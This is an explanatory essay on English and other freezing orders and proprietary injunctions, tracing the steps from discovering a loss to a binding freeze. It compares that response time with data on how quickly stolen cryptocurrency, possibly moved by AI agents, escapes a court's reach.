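# Freezing orders and the speed at which AI agents can move assets

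## What a freezing order is and whom it binds

A freezing order is a court order that forbids a person to dispose of assets, up to a stated value, while a claim against that person is undecided or the judgment is not yet enforced. Lawyers also call it a Mareva injunction, after an English shipping case of 1975. A claimant who wins after two years gains little if the defendant emptied every account in the first week. The order exists to prevent dissipation, which means moving, hiding or spending assets so that nobody can enforce a judgment against them.

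The claimant usually asks for the order in secret, so the defendant learns of it only after the judge has made it. This practice relies on the court acting, and the defendant's bank hearing of the order, before the money is gone. Software, including AI agents that decide on payments with little human approval, can now move assets between accounts and countries in seconds. How well a freezing order works at that speed depends first on what it does and whom it binds.

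### The cases of 1975

Until 1975 English courts would not protect an ordinary creditor before judgment. The main obstacle was *Lister v Stubbs*, a Victorian case about a foreman who had taken bribes from a supplier and invested them. The court held that his employers had only a claim for money and did not own the investments, so they could not stop him from parting with them (Collins, *The Territorial Reach of Mareva Injunctions*, 1989).

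On 20 May 1975 the shipping company Nippon Yusen Kaisha asked the Commercial Court in London to stop its opponent, Karageorgis, from taking money out of London banks. Mr Justice Donaldson refused. The Court of Appeal granted the order two days later, as Foxton recounts in *The Big Freeze* (2024), a lecture he gave as a Commercial Court judge.

The second case, *Mareva Compania Naviera SA v International Bulkcarriers SA* (1975), came a month later and gave the remedy its name. Shipowners had hired out the vessel *Mareva* for $3,850 a day. The charterers sub-let it for a voyage to India and received £174,000 in freight, which went into their account at a London bank. They paid the owners two instalments of hire, missed the third on 12 June, and telexed on 17 June that they had no alternative but to stop trading. The owners sued on 20 June. Donaldson thought *Lister* bound him, but he froze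 the account until five o'clock on 23 June so that the Court of Appeal could consider the point. The Court of Appeal continued the order that day. Lord Denning, who presided, relied on a statute that let courts grant injunctions wherever it was "just or convenient". The charterers had not yet sent the money abroad, but he observed that they could do so at any time.

Lawyers took to the new order quickly. By 1979, according to Foxton, one judge counted about 20 applications a month, nearly all of them successful. In 1982 Donaldson, who had refused the first application, called the order one of the law's two "nuclear weapons".

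### What the claimant has to show

A claimant today needs a good arguable case, a real risk of dissipation, and a judge who thinks the order just and convenient.

The first requirement sets a low threshold. Under the classic formula, the case must be more than barely capable of serious argument, but the judge need not think it has a better than even chance of success. In 2024 the Court of Appeal went further and equated this with the general test for interim injunctions, which is whether there is a serious issue to be tried. In *The Mareva at 50*, Popplewell (2025) defends that ruling, which he helped to write, but doubts that the choice of wording has often changed a result. The threshold is higher in Canada's federal courts, which require a strong prima facie case, and in New York, where the claim must be more likely than not to succeed.

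To show a risk of dissipation, the claimant must prove a real risk that a judgment would go unpaid without the order, but need not prove that the defendant means to cheat. The feared dealings must still be unjustified in some way, since the order is not supposed to stop a business from paying its suppliers. Popplewell leaves open what should happen to a defendant who has always planned to spend their savings on a trip around the world.

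An Ontario court held in 2024 that the speed at which an asset can move does not by itself prove the risk that a defendant will move it out of reach. The case was a dispute over digital collectibles, which the law firm Fasken describes in *Asking a Court to Freeze Crypto Assets*. The judge accepted that cryptocurrency is easy to move instantly and anonymously, but if that were enough, courts would freeze it routinely. The judge kept the freeze in place because the fraud claim was likely to succeed and the defendants' past conduct suggested they would probably try to move what was left. The need for such evidence will seldom hinder a theft victim, because the theft itself provides it. It could matter a good deal in a commercial dispute with a solvent company that uses fast software to run its treasury.

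The third requirement gets little attention in practice. Popplewell says that once a claimant has met the first two, judges usually grant the order as a matter of course. At a seminar in June 2025, judges and practitioners voted by show of hands on how the system was working, and the general view was that courts grant these orders too readily. Anyone proposing faster freezes needs to address that complaint.

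The order follows a standard form, the Ministry of Justice's *Model Order for a Freezing Injunction* (2025). The frozen amount is normally the value of the claim plus an allowance for interest and costs, and the respondent may use any assets above that amount. The respondent may also pay ordinary living expenses and legal fees, and carry on business in the ordinary way. They must list their assets, and can end the freeze by paying the full frozen amount into court. The order covers anything the respondent has power to deal with "as if it were the Respondent's own". It forbids disposal through other people or "in any other way", which on its face includes having a program make the transfer.

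### Hearing one side first

English rules normally require a claimant to give the other side at least three days' notice of an application for an injunction, which is enough time for someone who wants to empty an account to do so. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2025) therefore keep a long-standing exception. Where there is good reason, a judge may hear an application without notice, meaning that the respondent does not yet know about it, and where secrecy is essential the claimant need not give even informal warning.

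The judge then hears only one side, so the law places extra obligations on the claimant. The heaviest is full and frank disclosure, which requires the claimant to put all the material facts before the judge, including those that help the absent respondent. Bristows' *Freeze frame* (2025) records that the American owners of the Slush Puppie drinks brand obtained a worldwide freeze over £20 million of assets on 3 December 2024. After a contested hearing in February 2025, the High Court cancelled it because they had not made full disclosure and, according to Lewis Silkin's *High Court discharges freezing and imaging orders* (2025), declined to grant a fresh one. The same court cancelled another freeze for the same reason that year, in *Apollo XI v Nexedge Markets*, and Kingsley Napley's *2025 in Review* (2025) cites the two rulings to show how strict the duty is. Foxton thinks the duty has a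 weakness, because claimants now give judges such long lists of possible objections that the serious ones get lost, like the serious side effects listed in American drug advertisements.

The claimant also gives an undertaking in damages, a promise to the court to compensate the respondent if the court later finds that the order caused a loss and that the claimant should pay for it. The standard form extends the promise to outsiders and also covers their reasonable costs, such as a bank's cost of searching for accounts. This protection is imperfect because a claimant without money can still get an order, and Foxton points out that the respondent may be unable to collect on the promise even when the claim fails at trial.

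The last step is the return date, a second hearing usually held 7 or 14 days after the order, where the respondent can contest it. A wrongly granted freeze should therefore be short. Disclosure is harder to undo, because the respondent almost always has to reveal their assets before they can challenge the order, and, as Popplewell says, the opponent then has the information permanently.

Much of the time it takes to obtain a freezing order goes into honest disclosure, sworn evidence and the judge's reading. These safeguards make a secret hearing tolerable.

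### An order against people

A freezing order exposes certain people to punishment for contempt of court, which can mean a fine, prison or the seizure of their own property. It does nothing to the assets themselves, so it creates no mortgage over them and gives the claimant no priority if the respondent goes bankrupt.

The respondent is the first of those people, and often the least dependable. The order gets its practical force from outsiders, who can be punished for knowingly helping someone to break it. This principle is older than the Mareva case. Collins recounts that in the 1890s Edwin Murray, who was not a party to the injunction, went to prison for a month for putting on a boxing contest in London when he knew that a court had forbidden the tenant of the premises to hold one there.

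In 1982 the Court of Appeal applied the principle to banks in *Z Ltd v A-Z and AA-LL*, a fraud case in which the banks asked what they had to do. Lord Denning answered that a bank must freeze the customer's account as soon as it has notice of the order. The order also excuses the bank from its contract with the customer, so it can safely refuse to honour a cheque. The same reasoning applies to a cryptocurrency exchange, a company that trades digital tokens and holds them for its customers. A bank or exchange in this position is a third party with notice. It is less clear whether an AI agent, or the company operating it, can be one.

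According to Popplewell, freezing orders work primarily because a dishonest customer needs reputable firms to move the money, and those firms refuse to help. An order is therefore weak where the customer can move the money without such a firm.

A freezing order can fail even when the bank holding the money has been notified of it. In January 2001 the British customs authority froze the assets of two companies that owed it large sums in tax, and served the orders on Barclays by fax. Within hours of receiving each order, the bank authorised substantial payments out of the accounts. The authority won its cases against the companies but could not collect, so it sued the bank for negligence. The House of Lords unanimously rejected the claim in 2006. HSF Kramer (2006) explains that a bank does not volunteer to take on responsibility when it receives an order, and that it would be unfair to make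 it answer for the claimant's loss. The bank must obey the court, and commits contempt if it knowingly helps to break the order, but it is not liable to the claimant for damages if it makes a careless mistake. JD Supra's *Bank notified of a freezing injunction* reports that a Hong Kong court has since followed the decision.

In the Barclays case, the fax giving notice of the order reached the bank while the money was still there, but the money left anyway. Notice has to reach a person or system that can stop the payment, and the claimant bears the risk that it does not.

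The order is weaker still abroad. English courts have frozen assets worldwide since the late 1980s, but the standard form does not bind third parties abroad unless a local court enforces it. There is an exception for a firm that is subject to the English court, has received written notice at its premises in England or Wales, and can prevent the breach abroad. A bank with a London office may therefore have to act on an account elsewhere, whereas an exchange with no English presence can usually ignore the order until a court in its own country enforces it. According to CMS's *Worldwide freezing orders*, this limit protects third parties abroad from contempt but not from a civil claim for conspiring to strip the assets, and in one such case the court gave judgment for more than $26 million.

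A claimant can also apply directly to a court where the assets or the exchange are located. In 2021 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the British Virgin Islands, said that a court there could freeze a local company's assets in support of a lawsuit in Hong Kong. Foxton reads the decision as a broad statement of principle that English courts can also use. Wood and Morgan (2025), in *Insolvency officeholders’ powers to investigate and enforce cooperation*, are more cautious because the judges split four to three, the point was not needed to decide the case, and the judges did not declare it to be English law. In any case, English courts have had a separate statutory power to support foreign proceedings since 1982.

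### When the claimant says the assets are theirs

A freezing order supports a claim for money, while a proprietary injunction protects particular assets that the claimant says they own. Suppose a thief takes tokens worth £1 million and swaps them for other tokens. The victim can ask for a proprietary injunction over the stolen tokens and whatever the thief exchanged them for, provided the victim can trace them. A freezing order would instead cover any of the thief's assets, such as a flat or a savings account, up to a total value of £1 million.

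A proprietary injunction is in some ways easier to get than a freezing order. The claimant must show a serious claim to the asset and satisfy the court that holding it in place is the fairer course, but does not have to separately prove a risk of dissipation. The injunction is also stricter, because the respondent has no automatic right to pay living costs and lawyers out of property that may belong to someone else. Victims of theft commonly ask for both a proprietary injunction and a freezing order.

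Digital tokens fit this scheme reasonably well. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim, the two traditional categories in English law. *Digital fraud*, Farrer & Co's guide for victims, adds that this does not make every remedy available, and cites a 2026 case in which the High Court struck out a claim that treated the taking of Bitcoin as wrongful interference with goods. The guide also covers orders against persons unknown, defendants whom the order describes because nobody knows their names. A thief whom no one can identify has little reason to fear punishment for contempt, so such an order depends almost entirely on compliance by third parties who have notice of it.

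### The narrower American rule

Federal courts in the United States never adopted the Mareva injunction for ordinary debts. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), investors holding the unpaid notes of a Mexican road-building company feared that it would give its remaining assets to other creditors. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a federal court could not freeze those assets before judgment when the investors claimed only money and had no right in the assets themselves. Justice Scalia reasoned that federal courts have the powers that the English Court of Chancery had in 1789, which did not include the Mareva injunction because English courts first granted it in 1975. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that technology already allowed almost instant transfers abroad and that courts needed remedies to match.

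American claimants have other routes. State law may allow attachment, a seizure of property before judgment, although New York's version requires proof of an intent to defraud creditors or frustrate a judgment. Victims of theft have a better option, which is to claim the stolen assets themselves, much as in an English proprietary claim. This takes them outside the *Grupo Mexicano* rule and lets them ask for a temporary restraining order. A federal judge may grant one without notice if serious harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it, and it also binds outsiders who know of it and act together with the defendant. A victim who can no longer identify the stolen assets has much less chance of getting a federal court to freeze the thief's other property.

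### Wallets, blockchains, stablecoins and AI agents

A blockchain is a record of transfers that many computers keep in matching copies. The computers add new transfers in batches, under shared rules, and ordinarily no bank or registrar can reverse a transfer once it is settled. The record shows which tokens are held at which address, a string of characters that works roughly like an account number, but not who controls the address.

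A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret keys needed to approve transfers from an address. Many people leave their keys with an exchange, which a court can order to stop transfers. With a self-hosted wallet, only the user has the keys, so there is no company for a court to order.

A stablecoin is a token meant to match the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Both companies can block the tokens at a particular address, which is called an issuer freeze. This works even against a self-hosted wallet. Bitcoin has no equivalent because it has no issuer.

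An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as payments, with little or no human approval of each one. An ordinary payment program follows a fixed rule, such as paying the rent on the first of the month, while an agent is given a goal, such as earning the best return on a company's spare cash, and works out which transfers to make. It can move only assets that someone has given it access to, through a bank login or a wallet key. The people who run it can build in an agent-level hold, which makes the agent refuse or pause transfers of assets covered by a freezing order. A transaction delay is part of the payment system instead, and makes every transfer wait before it becomes final.

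### The assumption about notice

A freezing order holds an asset only if the response time is shorter than the asset's escape time. Response time is the time from the start of a loss until a freeze takes effect on the assets, and escape time is the time from the same moment until a given asset is beyond the freeze's reach.

The owners of the *Mareva* got their freezing order in time. Their debtor's money was in one London bank, within reach of the court, and it was still there six days after a telex announced that the charterers would stop trading. Farrer & Co's guide describes fraudsters who move value across platforms and countries in "minutes or hours", while victims need urgent court remedies "often in days rather than weeks". If both timescales are right, a without-notice order will often reach a bank or an exchange that no longer holds anything. The practice of applying in secret is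 still based on the assumption that notice of the order can arrive before the assets leave.

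## The steps from discovering a loss to a binding notice

A judge can grant a freezing order in an afternoon, but most of the response time usually passes before the application reaches the judge, and some passes afterwards. First, someone has to notice the loss, trace the assets and turn the findings into sworn evidence. The court then has to schedule a hearing and decide. If it grants the order, the claimant has to notify whoever holds the assets, who then has to block them.

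### Response time against escape time

If these seven steps follow one another, the response time is their sum:

*response time = detection + tracing + evidence + wait for a hearing + decision + notice + recipient's action*

Each asset has its own escape time, and the amount frozen is the total value of the assets whose escape time is longer than the response time.

The model is a simplification. Some steps overlap, since lawyers can draft while investigators are still tracing. Custodians also respond at different speeds, and one bank may act on an email within minutes while an exchange may leave it until Monday. An asset can also come back within reach, for instance when a thief moves tokens from a self-hosted wallet to an exchange to sell them. The model assumes this never happens, so it somewhat understates how much a slow order can freeze.

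The figures in this example are invented. A thief takes £1 million from a company and splits it four ways. The company notices after 12 hours. Tracing the money takes 24 hours, and preparing the evidence takes another 24. The lawyers wait 16 hours for a judge, who hears and decides the application in 3. Giving notice takes 1 hour, and the recipients need 4 hours to block the accounts. The total response time is 84 hours.

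| Amount (invented) | Where the thief sends it | Escape time | Frozen after 84 hours? | Frozen after 55 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £400,000 | Self-hosted wallet | 10 minutes | No | No |
| £250,000 | Exchange account, soon emptied | 6 hours | No | No |
| £200,000 | Second exchange, emptied later | 60 hours | No | Yes |
| £150,000 | Bank account, spent later | 240 hours | Yes | Yes |

The order catches £150,000. If the court could hear and decide the case instantly, the response time would fall by 19 hours to 65, but the order would still catch only £150,000 because the £200,000 leaves after 60 hours. If the court took as long as before but the company noticed the theft within 1 hour and traced the money in 6, the response time would fall to 55 hours and the order would catch £350,000. To catch the £250,000 as well, all seven steps would have to take less than six hours in total. Saving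 time increases the amount frozen only when it brings the response time below another asset's escape time.

### Noticing the loss

Detection can be the longest step. According to the High Court's judgment in *Lavinia Deborah Osbourne v Persons Unknown Category A & Ors* (2023), someone took two digital artworks, together worth between £3,000 and £5,000, from Osbourne's wallet on 17 January 2022. The artworks were non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are one-of-a-kind tokens. She discovered the loss 31 days later, on 17 February. She had a tracing report by 4 March and obtained an injunction on 10 March, 52 days after the artworks were taken. An automatic alert on the wallet might have saved most of the first 31 days.

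An alert would help the victim of a confidence trick less, because the victim makes the payments willingly. The High Court's judgment in *Wilden v Person Unknown* (2026) describes such a case. Stephen Wilden, who manages a German engineering company, had written off some bitcoin when a trading platform closed in 2021. On 1 December 2025 a man calling himself Brian Smith phoned and offered to recover it. Smith persuaded Wilden that the recovery required a series of payments, and over the next eight weeks Wilden sent about 32.46 bitcoin, worth nearly €2.6 million, in 49 transactions. On 26 January 2026 his password stopped working and Smith stopped answering. The deception had delayed any response to the earliest payments by as much as eight weeks.

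Large companies can watch for theft automatically, but someone still has to judge what an alert means. After thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, the tracing company Chainalysis received an alert within the first hour. The National reported that Chainalysis analyst Tom McLouth told a panel the transfers could have been Binance moving assets between its own wallets. A person had to decide whether to label them as suspected theft. A system that skipped this judgement would be faster but would presumably also flag more innocent transfers.

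### Tracing the assets

Investigators can start tracing at once, because blockchain records are public. How long they need depends on how often the thief has moved the tokens, whether the thief has mixed them with other people's, and how much proof the court will want.

Wilden's investigators dated their report 15 March 2026, 48 days after his password stopped working. The judgment gives no date for his first contact with them, so he may have spent part of that time looking for help. The investigators found that the fraudsters had combined his bitcoin with funds from other sources, then sent about 33.04 bitcoin to an exchange called HTX. To work out how much of that was his, they treated the last coins to enter a wallet as the first to leave it, and concluded that the transfers included all 32.46 of his missing bitcoin.

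The experts listed each transfer to the HTX exchange with its date, amount and receiving address. Freshfields, in *Tracing cryptoassets in the English High Court* (2026), credit this detail with persuading the judge. A rougher trace might have identified HTX sooner, but it would have been easier to challenge in court.

A thorough trace can go out of date while the investigators are still writing it up. Victims may be able to locate stolen tokens, but Enyo Law warns in *Recent guidance from the High Court on establishing jurisdiction in crypto-fraud claims* (2026) that the location can change at any moment. One practical answer is to send the exchange an early warning based on a rough trace and keep the full report for the judge.

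### Evidence, hearing and decision

An English court can act quickly once the evidence is ready. Osbourne obtained her injunction six days after her tracing report, and Wilden obtained his freezing order and proprietary injunction two days after his. Wilden had discovered the fraud 50 days before the order of 17 March, and he spent at most two of those days waiting for the court.

The High Court's judgment in *Vorotyntseva v MONEY-4 Ltd (t/a nebeus.com) & Ors* (2018) shows how short the court's part can be. In July 2018 Elena Vorotyntseva handed about 294 bitcoin and 400 ether, worth roughly £1.5 million, to a company called Nebeus to test its trading platform. She grew worried and wrote to the company over the summer. Her solicitors then asked it to confirm that it still held the currency, but it did not do so. At about half past six on the evening of 27 September, her lawyers told the other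 side that they were going to court. The case came before the court at 10.30 the next morning, and Mr Justice Birss announced the freezing order at about four o'clock.

His oral judgment took ten minutes, but the evidence took up much more of the day. Nebeus had offered to keep the currency where it was, and Vorotyntseva's side asked for proof that it was still there. The company produced two screenshots. One did not prove it, and on the other somebody appeared to have pasted her name over the original image. On a preliminary reading, the screenshots convinced the judge that there was a real risk of dissipation. He would not have seen them if the hearing had been held five minutes after the application.

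This case was easier than most thefts because the respondents had names and London solicitors, so nobody had to trace them. They had 16 hours' warning, which was ample time to move the currency if they had wanted to. But their barrister complained that it was too little time to prepare a defence, and Birss thought there was "some force" in that.

American courts can also move quickly once a victim applies. John Blum sent about $1.16 million in cryptocurrency to a fake exchange app in eight transactions between 17 March and 21 April 2023. When he tried to withdraw it, people posing as customer service told him to send more. The US District Court for the Northern District of Florida granted a temporary restraining order without notice in *Blum v. Defendant 1* on 13 December. The defendants had by then had nearly eight months since his last payment to move the cryptocurrency. The judge accepted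 that the matter was urgent because cryptocurrency can be transferred so quickly. The court held a hearing on 22 December and replaced the order with a longer-lasting injunction the next day.

Lawyers can prepare faster by keeping draft documents ready, but the duty of full and frank disclosure limits how much they can leave out. In one Hong Kong case, a claimant traced stolen cryptocurrency to Binance. Binance told the claimant that one of the addresses was a "hot wallet" in which it pooled many customers' deposits. On 25 November 2022, as Reed Smith recount, the claimant obtained injunctions without notice that covered the pooled wallet. The claimant had not shown the judge Binance's explanation. According to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong Court discharges proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency exchange Binance* (2025), the court cancelled the proprietary injunction over that wallet almost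 three years later, on 17 October 2025, both for this omission and because neither urgency nor secrecy had justified a hearing without notice.

### Giving notice

Service is the formal delivery of court papers. Courts normally expect a claimant to use a standard method, such as post or delivery to the other side's solicitors, but they can approve another method for a good reason. Email is now the obvious way to serve a fraudster known only by an email address. Courts have also accepted phone messages. White & Case's *You've been Airdropped* cites a 2019 decision in which an English court upheld an order for service by WhatsApp on a defendant in New Zealand.

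In June 2022 a New York court allowed the company LCX to serve unknown defendants through a blockchain. Bird & Bird's *The UK High Court permits service of legal proceedings via an NFT* describes how LCX's lawyers sent the wallet address a token containing a link to a website with the papers. The English High Court approved the same method three weeks later, in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*. CMS call this a first for English proceedings and note that the judge also allowed service by email. A court in Abu Dhabi has since had an order served through blockchains.

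Delivery is quick. In September 2022 Osbourne's investigators made tokens that showed the front page of a letter and a web address, and sent them to three wallets within nine minutes. The website held the orders and other court documents, and the lawyers could add new ones later without sending another token. Preparation took longer, as the court had approved the method eight days before the tokens were sent.

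It is harder to know whether anyone sees the papers. Enyo Law (2022) point out that a token arriving in a wallet does not usually trigger an alert, and that the owner may have to do something to open it. Nobody had replied to Osbourne's lawyers by the next hearing, on 10 October. In Blum's case, the person he knew as Mia Tara answered "Who are you?" within about a minute of his lawyers serving the papers by token. The ticks beside the WhatsApp message later turned blue, showing that someone had read it.

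No defendant came to Blum's hearing, though. A thief with a self-hosted wallet can read the order and transfer the tokens anyway, and prompt service may even lead the thief to move them sooner. Service gives the accused person a chance to object and lets the court continue with the case if nobody appears, but it does not block a transfer. One of Osbourne's artworks was moving between wallets in July 2022, four months after the injunction, and by late August someone had put it up for auction. The other seems to have stayed where it was, but there is no sign that the order was the reason.

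A custodian such as a bank or an exchange can stop a transfer once it has notice of the order, and it risks contempt if it knowingly allows one. The claimant should therefore tell the custodian first and the thief only once the block is in place. Contacting the exchange's legal or compliance staff directly also makes sense. Blum's investigator had linked the addresses to the exchanges MEXC, OKX and HTX, and the judge ordered him to send the injunction to those addresses as tokens. It is unclear whether anyone at an exchange with the power to block an account would have seen them.

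### What the recipient does next

The freeze takes effect only when the recipient blocks the asset, and in 2001 Barclays failed to block two companies' accounts in time. The High Court's judgment in *Commissioners of Customs & Excise v Barclays Bank Plc* gives the times, based on facts the court assumed to be true so that it could decide the legal question. The order against the first company, Brightstar, reached the bank by fax at 12.33 on 29 January, three days after the judge made it. At about 14.30 the bank let £1.24 million leave the account, which it later blamed on "operator error".

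The order against the second company, Doveblue, arrived at 11.38 the next day, within hours of being made. This time the bank's staff were changing the settings of Faxpay, a system for sending payment instructions directly to the bank's payment centre, so that Doveblue could no longer use it that way. At about 14.00, before they had finished, £1.06 million went out. The banks that received the money refused to return it. That left £563,124 in one account and £130,631 in the other.

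In each case, most of the money was lost in the roughly two hours between the fax and the block. A bank can shorten this delay by connecting its legal department to every system that can make a payment, so that one instruction stops them all. The block would also have to cover payments made by customers' AI agents.

An exchange can also freeze accounts before there is a court order. In the Hong Kong case, Binance agreed to freeze particular customer accounts for seven days, to give the police time to make a request or the claimant time to go to court. A hold like this stops withdrawals from those accounts without waiting for the evidence, the hearing and the decision. No judge has approved it, which may be why Davis Polk advise exchanges to keep such holds short. It also depends entirely on the exchange's willingness to help.

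### What was left to freeze in Wilden

HTX was not willing to help when Wilden's lawyers asked it to freeze the bitcoin, identify the account holder and preserve its records. It sent formulaic replies suggesting that he contact the police. The judge's order of 17 March required HTX's owner, the Panamanian company Huobi Global, to disclose information, but it did not. Neither Smith nor Huobi appeared on the return date of 14 May. On 5 June the High Court continued the injunctions and ordered both to pay Wilden's costs of £60,993.91.

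It is unknown how much bitcoin was left for these orders to freeze. The investigators traced 100 per cent of the loss to HTX, but that figure covers only what arrived there. The judgment gives no balance for the account on 17 March or any later date. The judge described Smith as "now in control" of the bitcoin. That may be true, but the evidence would look much the same if Smith had withdrawn everything in February.

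This is because of how exchanges hold customers' assets. Davis Polk explain that Binance soon moves a customer's deposit into a pooled wallet, after which the customer's share exists only as an entry in Binance's own accounts. If HTX works in the same way, the public trail ends at the pool, and only HTX can see whether Smith still has a balance. Reed Smith note that the decision does not appear to address whether the bitcoin entered a pooled wallet after reaching HTX. Pooling also matters legally, because earlier English cases suggest that an exchange which takes tokens into its pool and credits the customer may count as an innocent buyer, with a defence to the victim's claim of ownership.

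HTX's conduct was not unusual for the company. *The limits of litigation* (Peters & Peters, 2026) looked at the English cases with public documents in which a court had ordered Huobi to provide information, and found that it had failed to comply in those cases. It did obey an order to transfer cryptocurrency to a victim in at least one case. But while a custodian refuses to act, the delay is indefinite, and an order made on 27 January would have met the same obstacle as the one made on 17 March.

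### When the assets are abroad

When a case crosses a border, the claimant may also need the court's permission to serve a foreign company, a translation, and a second order from a court where the assets are. Since October 2022, English rules have made one of these steps easier by letting claimants serve requests for information on third parties abroad. Wilden used this rule to get permission to serve Huobi, but the permission did not make Huobi answer.

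Police face similar delays. At a conference in Bangkok in November 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Thanatus Kangruambutr of the Royal Thai Police described the difficulty of building a cross-border case from traced funds. "When we just finish writing the paperwork, the money is gone," he said, according to The National. He was describing one investigator's experience of criminal cases and gave no figures, but his account fits the civil cases, in which victims spent weeks or months preparing for court.

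The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 655/2014* (2014) lets a creditor ask a court in one member state for a European Account Preservation Order, which freezes money in a bank in another. The other country must recognise the order without any special procedure. The court does not tell the debtor about the application, and the debtor receives the papers only after the bank has reported what it has frozen.

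| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Court decides, creditor has no judgment yet | 10 working days |
| Court decides, creditor already has a judgment | 5 working days |
| Authorities pass the order on | "Without delay" |
| Bank freezes the money | "Without delay" |
| Bank reports what it froze | 3 working days, or 8 in exceptional circumstances |
| Service on the debtor begins | 3 working days after receipt of the bank's report |

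These limits are short by the standards of ordinary litigation, but ten working days is still two weeks. In the invented example, even the £150,000 in the bank account would be gone before the court had to decide. The limits also exclude some of the waiting, because a creditor without a judgment normally has to provide security (money or a guarantee to compensate the debtor if the order turns out to be wrong) before the court issues the order. Such a creditor usually also has to know which bank to name, because the Regulation's help with finding accounts is for creditors who already have a judgment or something similar. The procedure covers only money in bank accounts, so it would not have helped Wilden with his bitcoin.

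Creditors do not seem to use the European Account Preservation Order much. *Conference report ‘European Account Preservation Order’* (Santaló Goris, 2025) describes practitioners who found the standard forms hard to fill in, and Luxembourg creditors who often preferred their own country's procedure. German courts often demand security for the whole amount of the claim.

A legal dispute can also push a case far beyond the time limits. At the end of 2021, an Austrian court ordered the Maltese gambling company Mr Green to refund a player's losses, but the company did not pay. In 2024 the player applied for a preservation order over its accounts in four countries. The court in Vienna was unsure whether the company's behaviour several years earlier could show that the order was urgent, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-198/24* (2026),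 issued on 21 May 2026, held that old conduct can count, so later applicants will not have to wait for a ruling on that point. The player still needed a decision from the court in Vienna on an application that should have taken five working days.

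## How fast assets can be moved, and what AI agents add

Osbourne and Wilden each took about seven weeks to obtain an order. Whether that was too late depends on the escape time of the assets they had lost. The best figures on escape times come from cryptocurrency thefts, because a blockchain records the time of every transfer.

### The timing of 255 hacks

Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) covers 255 hacks in 2025, in which thieves took $4.04 billion. More than a third of that came from one theft, at the exchange Bybit in February. Global Ledger, a company that sells tools for tracing and monitoring cryptocurrency, timed the same five events in each case:

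- *Incident*: the hack itself.
- *Report*: the public learns of the hack.
- *First move*: the stolen funds first leave the hacker's wallet.
- *First deposit*: some of the funds reach a mixer or a company such as an exchange. A mixer pools many users' tokens so that outsiders cannot match what goes in with what comes out.
- *Last deposit*: the last of the funds reach a mixer or a company, and Global Ledger stops tracing.

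In the fastest case, the thief first moved the funds 2 seconds after the hack. That is too fast to do by hand, so a program was presumably ready. The funds moved before the public report in 76.4 per cent of cases, and in about a fifth of cases all of the funds had reached a mixer or a company by then. The quickest thief got all the funds to a mixer or a company in 2 minutes 57 seconds.

The average times are much longer. The first move came about 17 hours after the hack, the first deposit after 5.2 days and the last deposit after 9.3 days. At the time of the research, the thieves had either never moved or stopped moving 48.76 per cent of the stolen value.

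### Why the record and the average differ

A record time describes only one theft, and a few very slow thefts can raise an average well above the typical time. For example, if nine thieves moved their tokens after ten minutes and a tenth waited a week, the average would be about 17 hours. The real figures are similarly skewed. In the second half of 2025, 58 per cent of first moves came within 15 minutes, so the median was below that, but the average was nearly 19 hours.

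Global Ledger's headline that hackers doubled their speed during 2025 is based only on the fastest case in each half of the year, which took 4 seconds in the first half and 2 seconds in the second. But the average time to the first move rose from 15 hours to nearly 19, and the average time to the last deposit rose from 8 days to 10.6. Global Ledger sells monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to lead with the 2-second figure, though it also published the slower averages.

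The average for the last deposit probably leaves out the slowest thieves altogether. This is how the cases had progressed:

| Time since the hack | Share of cases in which the last deposit had happened |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 28.2% |
| 1 week | 41.5% |
| 29 days | 50.4% |
| Any time, including after more than a month | About 56% |

In the remaining 44 per cent or so, the thieves had presumably not finished, so there was no last deposit to include in the average.

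This table is more useful for judging a freezing order than the record or the average. An order that took effect after a week would come after the last deposit in about 42 per cent of cases, and waiting until day 29 would add only nine percentage points. On this measure, speed matters most on the first day, and after a week a claimant loses fairly little by spending a few more days on a better trace. But the table counts cases, not money, and in any one case most of the funds may have gone well before the last deposit.

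There is a bigger problem with reading these figures as escape times. Global Ledger treats mixers and exchanges alike because tracing becomes unreliable at both. The difference matters to a court, because a deposit at an exchange may bring stolen tokens back within its reach. Bitcoin is out of reach almost as soon as it enters a thief's self-hosted wallet, even if the thief never moves it again.

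Much of the unspent half is probably in wallets of this kind. Global Ledger counts only 9.5 per cent of the losses as frozen. More than a fifth of the frozen amount is $83.89 million that the hackers of the exchange Nobitex deliberately sent to addresses from which nobody can spend it. Because the thieves move slowly, investigators have time to follow the tokens and wait for them at an exchange, but a judge still has no power to stop the tokens before they get there.

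### Ten days to reach a mixer

A smaller study found a similar delay over a longer period. In *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 27 thefts from 2020 to 2025 in which thieves put about $1.1 billion through two mixers on the Ethereum blockchain. The stolen funds took a median of 10.5 days to get from their source to the mixer and, after leaving it, a median of 6.7 days to reach an exchange or another identifiable service.

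The researchers compared the thieves with other people who used the same mixers on the same days. The other users took a median of 2.8 hours to reach the mixer and 2 hours to reach a service afterwards. Both groups had the same technology, so it cannot explain why the thieves took days.

The sample includes only publicly known thefts that involved a mixer and left enough evidence for the researchers to check, so it omits thieves who avoided mixers or were never traced. One theft, from the Ronin network in 2022, supplied about a third of all the deposits, so a few large operations may have shaped the medians. Three of the 27 cases did not fit the slow pattern, because the thieves put the stolen funds directly into the mixer.

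### What slows a thief down

Settlement time does little to slow a thief. Ethereum adds a new batch of transfers about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every ten minutes, and some newer blockchains are faster than either. *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), by TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, describes a theft on 1 April 2026 in which thieves took $285 million from the trading platform Drift in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Because a court needs days to act, even an hour of settlement time would make little difference.

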